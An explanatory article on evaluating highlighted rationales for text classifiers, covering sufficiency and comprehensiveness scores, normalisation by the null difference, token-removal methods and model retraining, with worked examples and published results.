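# Fidelity curves and model retraining: finding irrelevant and redundant parts of highlighted explanations

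## Highlighted evidence and what can be wrong with it

In machine learning, a rationale is the part of an input that a person or an algorithm highlights as evidence for a classifier's decision. It can be a set of words or sentences in a text, or a set of pixels in an image. Researchers usually grade a rationale with one or two summary scores, which can hide highlighted words that are irrelevant to the decision or that repeat one another. Fidelity curves and model retraining are two methods for finding these faults. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) used both to examine human highlights in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*.

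A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. It learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled. For each new text it produces a probability for every class, and the probabilities add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence. Take an invented review of thirteen words:

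> Saw this dull, tedious film on Tuesday. Clumsy acting, cheap ending, not funny.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative, and an annotator highlights "dull", "tedious", "Tuesday", "not" and "funny" as the evidence. A computer stores the highlight as the mask 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, with a one for each highlighted word and a zero for each of the others. The highlighted words are the rationale, and the remaining words are its complement. The mask makes it possible to run the classifier on only the rationale or only the complement and see how the probability changes.

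### Convincing highlights and faithful ones

Some rationales come from people. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight the phrases that justified a film review's label, hoping that a classifier with these hints would need fewer examples. Other rationales come from attribution methods, which score each word's importance to a single prediction. LIME, a well-known attribution method, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. A cut-off then turns the scores into a mask. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, kept as many top-scoring words as annotators had highlighted on average in the same dataset.

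A highlight is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must test the two separately. In their fictional example, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, but none of the highlights reflect how the classifier reached its answer.

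Real methods show a milder form of the same split. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention, the weights that a neural network gives to words as it computes. Attention agreed better with human highlights (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the words it scored highest mattered less to the model. Deleting them lowered the model's confidence by 0.129 on average, compared with 0.187 for LIME's top-scoring words.

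*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that overlap with human highlights is a common measure of plausibility, and *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) still uses it. The distinction also applies to explanations that language models write in full sentences. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a fluent reason should be credited as reason-like text, but not with identifying where the decision came from.

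Human highlights are an unreliable standard. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, in *Explaining Why*, had 332 people label the same ten film reviews and highlight their reasons. The participants agreed almost unanimously on the labels, but their agreement on the highlights was around 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The median participant highlighted about 12% of the words, or about 5% when the software did not allow dragging across a phrase.

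Human highlights can still be useful despite this. Because the field was using them as the gold standard for machine-made highlights, Carton and colleagues judged them by a model's behaviour, as researchers judge machine-made ones. They found that human highlights do not necessarily do well on this test.

### Four properties of highlighted words

A highlight can score badly for several reasons, and one that scores well can still contain a lot of unnecessary text. In the extreme case, Carton and colleagues point out, a highlight that covers the entire text necessarily preserves the prediction, and removing it removes all the evidence. They therefore distinguish four properties.

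The review above can illustrate all four with a simple hypothetical classifier. Its confidence in "negative" is 0.5 for an empty text. It adds 0.1 if "dull" or "tedious" or both occur, 0.1 for "clumsy", 0.1 for "cheap", and 0.1 if "not" and "funny" occur together. The full review therefore gets 0.9.

| Property | Words | First word alone | Second word alone | Both words alone | Review without the first | Review without both |
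|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | on, Tuesday | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Redundancy | dull, tedious | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dependency | not, funny | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Brevity | clumsy, cheap | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Irrelevant words don't affect the prediction in any combination with other words. Redundant words carry the same evidence, so removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction. Dependent words support the prediction only when they occur together. (A real classifier would probably count "funny" on its own as praise.) A highlight has brevity when nearly every word in it adds something of its own.

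Deleting "on" leaves the confidence at 0.9 because the word is useless. Deleting "dull" also leaves it at 0.9, although "dull" is good evidence, because "tedious" provides the same evidence. Someone who tested the words one at a time and removed every word that made no difference would remove both "dull" and "tedious", and the confidence would fall by 0.1. To tell irrelevance from redundancy, a test has to remove words in combination, or show them to the model without the words that duplicate them. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, had already made the general point that a feature has no well-defined value in isolation. It may help only alongside other features, or only when correlated features are absent.

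Human highlights include irrelevant words partly because people mark whole phrases. Sullivan and colleagues found that participants who could drag the cursor tended to select "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click each word tended to stop at "worst movie". Zaidan and Eisner call the extra features included this way "innocent bystanders", and their model of annotators allows for people who dislike ending a highlight mid-phrase. For readers, the extra words aren't a flaw, because a whole phrase is easier to understand.

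### Where the duplicate lies

Redundancy comes in two forms, which require different tests. If the annotator highlights both "dull" and "tedious", the duplicate lies inside the rationale. Shrinking the rationale exposes it, because "dull" alone gives the same confidence, 0.6, as the pair. Deleting the whole rationale from the review does not, because both words disappear at once and the confidence falls to 0.8, as it should.

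If the annotator highlights only "dull", its duplicate, "tedious", is in the unhighlighted text. Shrinking the rationale doesn't reveal the redundancy, because the rationale contains only one of the two words. Deleting "dull" from the review does reveal it, because "tedious" keeps the confidence at 0.9. But the confidence would also stay at 0.9 if "dull" were irrelevant, so the experimenter also has to run the model on "dull" alone and check that the confidence rises above 0.5.

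Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, found more than one personal attack in 29% of the attacking comments they examined. Carton and colleagues' 2020 paper includes a comment in which the annotator highlighted one insult and missed another. The highlighted insult alone was enough to preserve the model's prediction entirely, but deleting it lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001.

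Researchers disagree about whether a missed duplicate is a defect. Carton, Mei and Resnick had content moderation in mind, where a user who is shown only one insult as the reason for removing a comment may conclude that the other insult was acceptable. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, argue that if a review contains the word "great" twice, highlighting one occurrence is a valid justification. They want complete highlights for a narrower reason, which is that nobody can measure whether a highlight is faithful if the model used the other "great". Both positions seem right for their own purposes, because a moderator needs to see every attack, while someone who wants to know why a review counts as positive needs only one "great".

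Machine-generated highlights also contain irrelevant or redundant phrases. Carton, Mei and Resnick trained one network to choose a highlight and a second to predict from it, with a penalty for length. They then removed the highlighted phrases one at a time. In 65% of cases, the removal improved the system's overall score, which rewards both accuracy and shortness. In the other cases, it worsened the score by so much that the average effect across all removals was negative. Removing phrases one at a time shows that many are individually unnecessary, but it cannot distinguish the irrelevant ones from the redundant ones.

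### Two methods and six datasets

To draw a fidelity curve, an experimenter keeps the trained model fixed and deletes a growing random share of the highlighted words (the rationale). The curve tracks either sufficiency, which is how close the model comes to its original prediction from the rationale alone, or comprehensiveness, which is how much its confidence falls when it sees only the rest of the text (the complement). Both measures describe only that model. In a retraining experiment, the experimenter trains a new model on either the rationale or the complement and measures how often it predicts the right label. Its accuracy reflects the evidence in the data that a model of that kind can learn to use.

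Fidelity curves and retraining can give different results without either being wrong. Suppose a classifier has learned to judge films by words for boredom and ignores "clumsy". Deleting "clumsy" from the highlights will never change its output, so a fidelity curve will show the word as irrelevant to that classifier. But a new model trained only on the highlights may learn that "clumsy" goes with bad reviews and predict well from it.

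Neither idea began in 2020. Zaidan and colleagues had already trained classifiers on reviews with the highlighted phrases cut out, and DeYoung and colleagues had measured how a model's output changes as important words disappear in order of their scores. The 2020 paper added the random deletion of highlighted words and put it beside retraining on the highlighted text, so as to learn what kind of evidence human highlights contain. It used six datasets, with these average lengths and highlighted shares:

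| Dataset | Task | Words per text | Share highlighted | All evidence expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Does a Wikipedia comment contain a personal attack? | 51.8 | 19.1% | Yes |
| SST | Is a snippet of a film review positive or negative? | 19.3 | 34.6% | Yes |
| Movie | Is a full film review positive or negative? | 774.3 | 11.3% | No |
| MultiRC | Is an answer to a question about a passage true? | 321.7 | 22.9% | Yes |
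| FEVER | Does a Wikipedia passage support or refute a claim? | 320.7 | 24.0% | No |
| E-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 21.3 | 25.2% | Yes |

The last column shows what Carton and colleagues expected for each dataset, and their reasons differ. For WikiAttack, forty students highlighted whatever they considered a personal attack, and a word belongs to the rationale if most of the roughly four students who read the comment marked it. For SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase instead of highlighting text, and Carton and colleagues built rationales from the phrases with stronger ratings than any smaller phrase inside them. A MultiRC rationale consists of the two to four sentences a reader needs to answer the question, so the sentences depend on one another by design. In FEVER, the highlighted evidence is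 a single unbroken stretch of the passage, so it may omit other evidence.

Under the Movie guidelines, annotators did not need to mark everything and were probably working too hard if they went back over a paragraph. DeYoung and colleagues later paid people to highlight 200 of these reviews exhaustively. About 9% of the text was highlighted in the original training reviews, compared with 19% in the exhaustive set for which they report a figure. Missed evidence accounts for only part of that gap, because the exhaustive annotators also marked longer passages. They highlighted about 12 passages per review, averaging 12.8 words each, while the original training reviews had about 9, averaging 7.7 words. The longer passages may include irrelevant words along with the missing evidence.

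Researchers disagree about two of the table's entries. DeYoung and colleagues treat FEVER's highlights as more or less complete, and Wiegreffe and Marasović reject the "yes" for E-SNLI. They cite the instructions in *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which encouraged annotators to state every relevant element but accepted a single one for contradictory or neutral pairs. For neutral pairs, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence. If a test finds evidence outside an E-SNLI highlight, the annotator may therefore still have followed the instructions.

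Highlights can't show the evidence for some labels. A harmless comment, for example, is harmless because it contains no attack, and no particular words show that. Accordingly, annotators in WikiAttack marked about 35% of the words in attacking comments and under 5% in the others. In E-SNLI, the share is close to 40% when the second sentence follows from the first and 16% for neutral pairs. The amount of highlighting can therefore be a clue to the label, regardless of which words are highlighted.

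## Scoring a rationale against the full and the empty input

A fidelity curve begins with a score for the whole rationale. Let p(S) be the probability that the classifier assigns to its original prediction when given only the words in S. For example, if it classified the full review as negative, p(S) is the probability of "negative", even for a fragment that it would classify as positive.

DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores for the ERASER benchmark:

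> sufficiency = p(full) − p(rationale)
>
> comprehensiveness = p(full) − p(complement)

In the film review, p(full) is 0.9. The highlighted words ("dull", "tedious", "Tuesday", "not" and "funny") give 0.7 on their own. The complement, which still contains "clumsy" and "cheap", also gives 0.7. Both scores are therefore 0.2, and they would still be 0.2 if the annotator had left out "Tuesday".

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it should lower the model's confidence. It also has low sufficiency in this version, because the rationale alone should keep the confidence about the same. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the rationale raises the model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues call that counter-intuitive if the highlighted words were the reason for the prediction.

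### Sign conventions and clipping

Carton and colleagues reversed the direction of sufficiency and replaced negative differences with zero, which is known as clipping:

> sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale))
>
> comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(complement))

Both scores now run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The film review gets 0.8 for sufficiency and 0.2 for comprehensiveness.

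The field never settled on one direction. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, flip ERASER's sign without adding the 1, so the same highlight can have three different sufficiency scores:

| Version | Sufficiency | Film review | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | p(full) − p(rationale) | 0.2 | Lower |
| Hsia and colleagues | p(rationale) − p(full) | −0.2 | Higher |
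| Carton and colleagues | 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale)) | 0.8 | Higher |

Papers from 2026 still differ on whether higher or lower sufficiency is better. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), on explanations that cross from one language to another, treats higher as better, while Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, keep ERASER's direction. If a results table has a row for random highlights, that row usually shows which direction the table uses. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report 0.330 for random words and 0.093 for LIME's, so lower must be better. From here on, higher sufficiency is better unless the text names ERASER's version.

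Clipping hides the difference between words that lower the model's confidence in its prediction and words that have no effect. If removing a highlight raises the confidence from 0.90 to 0.95, the clipped comprehensiveness is 0. Clipping also raises averages. If removal lowers the confidence by 0.05 in half of the texts and raises it by 0.05 in the other half, the plain average is 0 and the clipped average is 0.025.

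Carton and colleagues compared clipped and unclipped scores on human highlights and found that clipping made little difference. Clipping could matter more for machine-generated highlights. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues report an average ERASER sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME. This means that, on average, the model assigned a higher probability to its prediction when given only LIME's top words than when given the whole passage. A clipped score would hide this increase.

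### The null difference

The classifier assigns "negative" a probability of 0.5 when given no text, so an annotator who highlighted nothing would get a sufficiency of 1 − (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6. For this review, the useful part of the scale therefore runs from 0.6 to 1, and a sufficiency of 0.8 is only halfway along that range.

Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, which is p(full) − p(empty), again clipped at zero. It is 0.4 for the film review. The size of the null difference depends on how common each class is in the data, on the model's learned preference for one class over another, and on how cautious its probabilities are. They use it to rescale both scores:

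> normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency of the rationale − sufficiency of an empty rationale) / (1 − sufficiency of an empty rationale)
>
> normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness of the rationale / comprehensiveness of the whole text

The formulas look different, but they measure the same quantity on two different inputs. Define the value of any set of words S as its share of the distance between the empty input and the full one:

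> v(S) = (p(S) − p(empty)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

The value v is 0 for the empty input and 1 for the full text. Without clipping, the 1 and the p(full) cancel in the numerator of normalised sufficiency, which leaves p(rationale) − p(empty). The denominator is 1 − (1 − p(full) + p(empty)), or p(full) − p(empty). Normalised sufficiency is therefore v(rationale).

Normalised comprehensiveness is p(full) − p(complement) divided by p(full) − p(empty), the drop from removing the whole text. The numerator equals the denominator minus (p(complement) − p(empty)), so the ratio is 1 − v(complement). In the film review, v is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.5 for both the rationale and the complement, so both normalised scores are 0.5.

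In this form, the gap between the two scores, normalised sufficiency minus normalised comprehensiveness, equals v(rationale) + v(complement) − 1. The gap is zero in the film review, where the evidence inside the highlight and the evidence outside it add up. It is positive when the two parts duplicate each other. In the comment with two insults and only one highlighted, either insult is enough on its own, so sufficiency is close to 1 and comprehensiveness is close to 0.

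A negative gap means that the model needs both the highlighted words and the rest of the input to keep its prediction. In an E-SNLI example from Carton and colleagues, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" on it in the second, and the annotator highlighted those two words. The raw sufficiency was 0.002 and the raw comprehensiveness 0.999, so the model abandoned its prediction when given only the highlighted words or only the rest. A person would find the two words sufficient. Carton and colleagues attribute the low sufficiency to the model, which had not learned the rule that connects the words, and they count the score as a failure of the metric.

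Normalising cannot reverse the order of two rationales for the same text and model, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. Normalising matters when comparing scores across texts, classes and models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) found this pattern using different reference points, the lowest and highest scores possible for each input. Rescaling substantially changed the ranking of models but preserved the ranking of attribution methods within each model.

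The experimenter also has to decide what counts as an empty input. Carton and colleagues delete every word, while *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) replaces the text with a sequence of zeros. This choice can change p(empty), and therefore every normalised score.

### An empty highlight with a near-perfect score

Most harmless comments in WikiAttack have nothing highlighted, which shows why rationales need to be scored against the full and the empty input. The invented probabilities below are for a model that predicts a comment is harmless unless the input contains an insult. Each column gives the probability of the model's predicted class.

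| | Harmless comment, nothing highlighted | Attacking comment, insult highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| p(full) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| p(empty) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| p(rationale) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| p(complement) | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Null difference | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.00 | 0.71 |

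Judged by raw sufficiency, the empty highlight (0.97) beats the highlighted insult (0.90). After normalising, it gets 0 and the insult gets 0.88.

Real data show a similar pattern. One harmless comment in Carton and colleagues' paper reads "makes sense . have a good one .", and its empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. Across the dataset, raw sufficiency was higher for harmless comments than for attacks, which was puzzling because annotators had highlighted so little text in the harmless ones. After normalisation, the harmless class scored barely above an empty rationale.

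### The same highlights in different models

Carton and colleagues scored the human highlights in all six datasets with four types of model. Logistic regression adds up a learned weight for each word, and a random forest combines many decision trees. The other two, an LSTM and RoBERTa, are neural networks. The LSTM reads the words in order, and RoBERTa learned from a large body of text before it was trained on the task. RoBERTa was the most accurate on every dataset.

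RoBERTa also gave the human highlights some of their worst sufficiency scores. On five of the six datasets, its raw sufficiency was lower than that of logistic regression or the random forest. Raw sufficiency favours hesitant models, so the weaker models' higher scores don't show that they made better use of the highlights. An empty highlight gets a sufficiency of 0.9 from a hesitant model that gives 0.6 to the full text and 0.5 to the empty one, but only 0.51 from a confident model that gives 0.99 and 0.5. Normalising the scores removed the weaker models' general advantage.

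Raw comprehensiveness showed the opposite bias. It was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for the two simple models. This is partly because removing words can't lower a model's confidence by more than its initial confidence. Hsia and colleagues point out that high initial confidence leaves more room for comprehensiveness and less for their version of sufficiency.

The scores also differed between classes. In FEVER, removing the evidence affected RoBERTa more when the passage refuted the claim than when it supported it. This difference largely disappeared after normalising, so Carton and colleagues attribute it to the model's bias. In Movie and MultiRC, comprehensiveness remained higher for the negative class (for MultiRC, false answers), which the null difference cannot explain. They suggest that both the meaning of the task and how the model learned it contribute. Balanced data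 does not prevent such biases. RoBERTa learned to favour "neutral" on E-SNLI even though the dataset has equal numbers of each class.

Even a single model's scores change during training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one epoch (one pass through the training data), but its normalised scores kept changing. Sufficiency on FEVER fluctuated noticeably, and comprehensiveness on MultiRC did not peak when accuracy did. Most of these changes were modest, but Carton and colleagues warn that they could determine the outcome of a close comparison between two explanation methods. A researcher who compares two methods on one trained model should therefore repeat the comparison on others before concluding that one method is better.

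A rationale can score highly even when the model is inaccurate. When Carton and colleagues varied a training setting for logistic regression, accuracy and the normalised scores generally rose together. On MultiRC, however, the normalised scores rose even though accuracy never became much better than trivial.

Later studies also found that the scores depend on the model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports a large difference in sufficiency on E-SNLI between BERT and three other networks of similar size. Hsia and colleagues raised both scores dramatically by changing how a model responds to shortened texts, while leaving its predictions and highlights for ordinary texts as they were. The null difference can't correct for such a change, because it uses the model's output only on the full text and the empty one.

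### When the null difference is too small

Normalising divides by the null difference, so it becomes unreliable when that number is close to zero. Carton and colleagues had this problem with logistic regression on SST, a dataset of film-review snippets. The model's probabilities were often between 0.5 and 0.7, the null differences were small, and the human highlights got very high scores for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

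Suppose such a model gives 0.55 to the full snippet, 0.52 to the empty input, 0.56 to the rationale and 0.51 to the complement. The null difference is 0.03, so normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness are both 0.04 / 0.03, or 1.33. Clipping turns both into a perfect 1, although the model's output barely changed across the four inputs. If p(empty) is at least p(full), the clipped null difference is zero and both ratios are undefined.

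The classes that most need normalising have the same weakness. In the invented harmless comment above, the null difference was also 0.03, so highlighting a single word that moved the probability from 0.95 to 0.96 would raise normalised sufficiency from 0 to 0.33. Real scores seem to be similarly unstable. Of the six datasets, WikiAttack and E-SNLI had the most variable normalised sufficiency, and they are also the two in which the amount of highlighting depends most on the class. It is safer to publish the null difference next to the normalised scores and to check whether the result holds without the texts where that difference is tiny.

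### Court cases and expert judgement

Researchers still use the normalised scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) recommends them for comparing models and tasks more fairly. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, used them on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and also asked a lawyer to evaluate the highlights.

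Their classifier predicts whether the court found a human rights violation. They trained it on a balanced set of cases, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. They compared two ways of producing highlights. MaRC adjusts a mask until the highlighted text supports the prediction and the remaining text does not, while keeping the highlight compact. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the highlight that changes the model's output most.

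For the expert test, the researchers chose ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. The expert saw only the highlighted passages and judged whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

| Highlights | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both expert tests |
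|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |

Many of MaRC's highlights were fragments, such as dates without events or clauses without a subject. A second lawyer highlighted the same ten cases by hand and mostly chose whole paragraphs or long stretches of them, for a total of 91 passages and 3,959 tokens (words or pieces of words). MaRC highlighted more text, with 168 passages and 5,183 tokens, but still left out what a reader needed to follow the case.

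The scores concern faithfulness and the expert was judging plausibility, so their results are compatible. The model may have relied on fragments that no lawyer would accept as reasons. With ten cases and one expert, the study is too small to show how often this happens, but it does show that a high normalised score is no evidence of a convincing explanation.

A normalised score of 0 corresponds to a blank input, which is a lower standard than a random highlight. Random highlights scored 0.25 for sufficiency, so ISR's 0.28 is barely better than chance.

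MaRC's lead is less impressive than it looks, because its procedure directly optimises the two properties that the scores measure. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, showed how effective this can be by searching for the word ranking that maximised comprehensiveness minus ERASER sufficiency on film-review snippets. Their ranking got 0.740 for comprehensiveness and 0.020 for ERASER sufficiency, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best existing method. They defend such a search because its rankings also did well on several other tests and they found no strong evidence that it exploited quirks of the model. In the court cases, however, ISR did better than MaRC when Namazov and colleagues removed equal shares of text for each method and retrained the classifier.

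A classifier can be accurate on highlights with low sufficiency, because its confidence can fall a long way before a different class becomes the most probable. Attention-based highlights had a normalised sufficiency of 0.26, about the same as random ones. But the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.73 on the attention-based highlights alone, close to its 0.77 on full cases.

### Two scores, opposite rankings

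Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two highlights differently, even for the same input and model. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an invented model with four input features. Its output is 20 when all four are present and 0 when none are, and adding a feature never lowers it. Dividing by 20 turns the outputs into probabilities. The empty input then gives 0 and the full input gives 1, so these probabilities are also the values v(S).

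| Highlighted features | Output from the rationale | Output from the complement | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 are the better highlight by sufficiency, because they produce 7 on their own, while features 3 and 4 produce only 6. Features 3 and 4 are better by comprehensiveness, because removing them leaves features 1 and 2, which together produce almost nothing, while removing features 2 and 3 leaves features 1 and 4, which still produce 5. Normalising can't resolve the conflict, because the scores in the table are already normalised.

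The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, the rankings found by search had the best average on both scores, so the same explanation is often better on both.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that when the scores conflict, neither is the correct measure of faithfulness in general. A highlight can mean that the prediction depends on the marked words or that those words are enough to support it, and the highlight alone doesn't show which. The choice of measure has to depend on the highlight's purpose. Comprehensiveness suits a moderator who must see every attack, while sufficiency suits a reader who wants one good reason. *Lost in Interpretation* treats rising sufficiency with falling comprehensiveness as a warning sign, because the highlighted evidence makes a good justification by itself but the model could have reached the same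 label from other parts of the text.

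## Choosing how to remove tokens

Every fidelity score requires running the classifier on a text with some tokens (words or pieces of words) removed. The experimenter can delete a token and close the gap, replace it with a neutral mask token, or fill the gap with other plausible words. The table shows the result of using each method to remove "not" from "cheap ending, not funny".

| Method | Result | What it requires | What it can add by accident |
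|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | cheap ending, funny | Nothing extra | New neighbours for the remaining words |
| Masking | cheap ending, ___ funny | A model that knows the mask token | An unfamiliar symbol, and a trace of where words were |
| Filling in | cheap ending, very funny | A second language model and many extra runs | New evidence, or the old evidence again |

Deletion works with any classifier, but it shortens the text and can change its meaning. Here it turns a complaint into praise. Masking keeps the remaining words in their places. BERT and RoBERTa were first trained with a mask token, by predicting hidden words, but usually with only about 12% or 15% of tokens hidden. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) warn in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that the models are also likely to forget the token when they are trained on a specific task.

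Filling in the removed tokens produces the most natural text. A careful version uses a language model to generate many possible replacements, runs the classifier on each result and averages the outputs, giving more weight to more likely replacements. But if the language model replaces "not" with "hardly", the replacement restores the evidence that the experimenter meant to remove, and "not" looks unnecessary. For images, the ROAD method fills in removed pixels from their neighbours.

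Two other methods work inside the network. One sets all the numbers that represent a token to zero. The other changes the attention mask so that the network does not use the token when it processes the rest of the text.

### Missing evidence or a strange input

Classifiers normally learn from complete texts, so a review with most of its words missing is out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. When the film classifier's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 without the highlighted words, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unusual form of the remaining text. The test cannot distinguish between these causes because it produces only one number.

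Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to this usual way of stating the problem. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because the experimenter replaced some words and the output changed. They worry instead that training never taught the model how to respond to such inputs, so its response depends heavily on accidents such as the network's random initial weights.

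Their example is a model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking a word leaves only the mask token, so the word's importance is its own score minus the mask token's score, which is arbitrary because the token never occurred in training. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but this one partly reflects chance. Both versions of the argument lead to the same remedy, but the second is easier to test, because an experimenter can retrain the model from a different random start and see whether the scores change.

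### Which method disturbs a model least

Hase and colleagues compared the five methods on BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on SNLI, the source of E-SNLI's sentence pairs, and ten on SST-2, a two-class version of SST. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Because every method removed the same tokens, Hase and colleagues attributed differences in accuracy between methods to how unfamiliar the resulting inputs were.

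The attention mask and the mask token did the least damage. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask with RoBERTa, and zeros were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token with BERT.

Filling in removed tokens with a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, although its texts look the most natural. Here, accuracy is a poor test of how familiar the texts are to the classifier, because a good classifier should change its answer if the language model replaces "dull" with "charming". The low accuracy may come from misleading replacements rather than strange-looking texts.

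Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found the opposite order for deletion and masking. They measured BERT's sufficiency-accuracy on human rationales, which is how often the model predicts the true label from only the highlighted text. When BERT was trained only on full inputs, deletion gave higher sufficiency-accuracy than masking on MultiRC, FEVER and E-SNLI. On MultiRC, the rationales alone gave 74% accuracy, compared with 68% for the full text.

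The disagreement may come partly from the kind of text left after removal. MultiRC and FEVER rationales consist of whole sentences, so deleting everything else leaves readable prose, while masking a typical MultiRC passage leaves about 50 real tokens among more than 280 masks. The 2021 comparison of five methods deleted tokens at random, which leaves disconnected words. But E-SNLI rationales are also scattered words, and deletion still did better there, so this can't be the whole explanation. The best removal method for one dataset may not be the best for another.

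### How strange inputs distort a fidelity curve

Strange inputs are a bigger problem for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness, because sufficiency curves use inputs with much more of the text removed. In the six datasets of the 2020 study, annotators highlighted between 11% and 35% of the words on average. A sufficiency curve runs from the rationale alone to an empty text, so even its fullest input lacks roughly two thirds of the text or more. A comprehensiveness curve runs between the full text and the complement, which lacks only the highlighted words.

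An unfamiliar input can lower the model's confidence at the rationale end of the sufficiency curve, making good evidence look insufficient. At the empty end, the model's answer may be close to arbitrary. When Madsen and colleagues masked every token for RoBERTa models trained only on full texts, the models performed worse on average than a rule that always chooses the most common class.

An arbitrary answer to the empty text also distorts normalised scores along the whole curve, because the null difference depends on that answer. In the film review, p(full) is 0.9, and the model gives 0.7 for both the rationale and the complement. Only the model's response to an empty text changes in the table.

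| p(empty) | Null difference | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Strange inputs can also produce the same curves as the faults the experimenter is looking for. Suppose a model predicts "negative" with 0.9 confidence for any short fragment. As the experimenter removes words from the highlight of a negative review, the confidence stays the same, so the words look irrelevant or redundant. For a positive review, the confidence in "positive" drops sharply after a few deletions, as if the highlighted words all depended on one another.

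At the complement end of a comprehensiveness curve, the most likely error is that the gaps left by removed words lower the model's confidence, whichever words were removed. This makes irrelevant words look like evidence.

### Training a model on incomplete texts

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well as full ones, which makes it "adapted" rather than "unadapted". Hase and colleagues doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random.

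The adapted models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on reduced inputs, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. This comparison excluded the filling-in method because it required too much computation to use in training. On complete texts, the adapted models lost an average of 0.7 points in accuracy across six datasets.

Adaptation also changed the explanation scores. In one test, a search tried many random highlights for each text and kept the best. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of these highlights fell from 55.8 points with unadapted models to 31.6 with adapted ones (100 points is a probability of 1). On SNLI, ERASER's version of sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.5 to 15.4. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

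Adapting the models even changed the order of the attribution methods. Anchors, which searches for words that preserve the prediction, had a better ERASER sufficiency than LIME on SNLI with unadapted models (11.9 against 20.0) but a worse one with adapted models (31.0 against 27.1).

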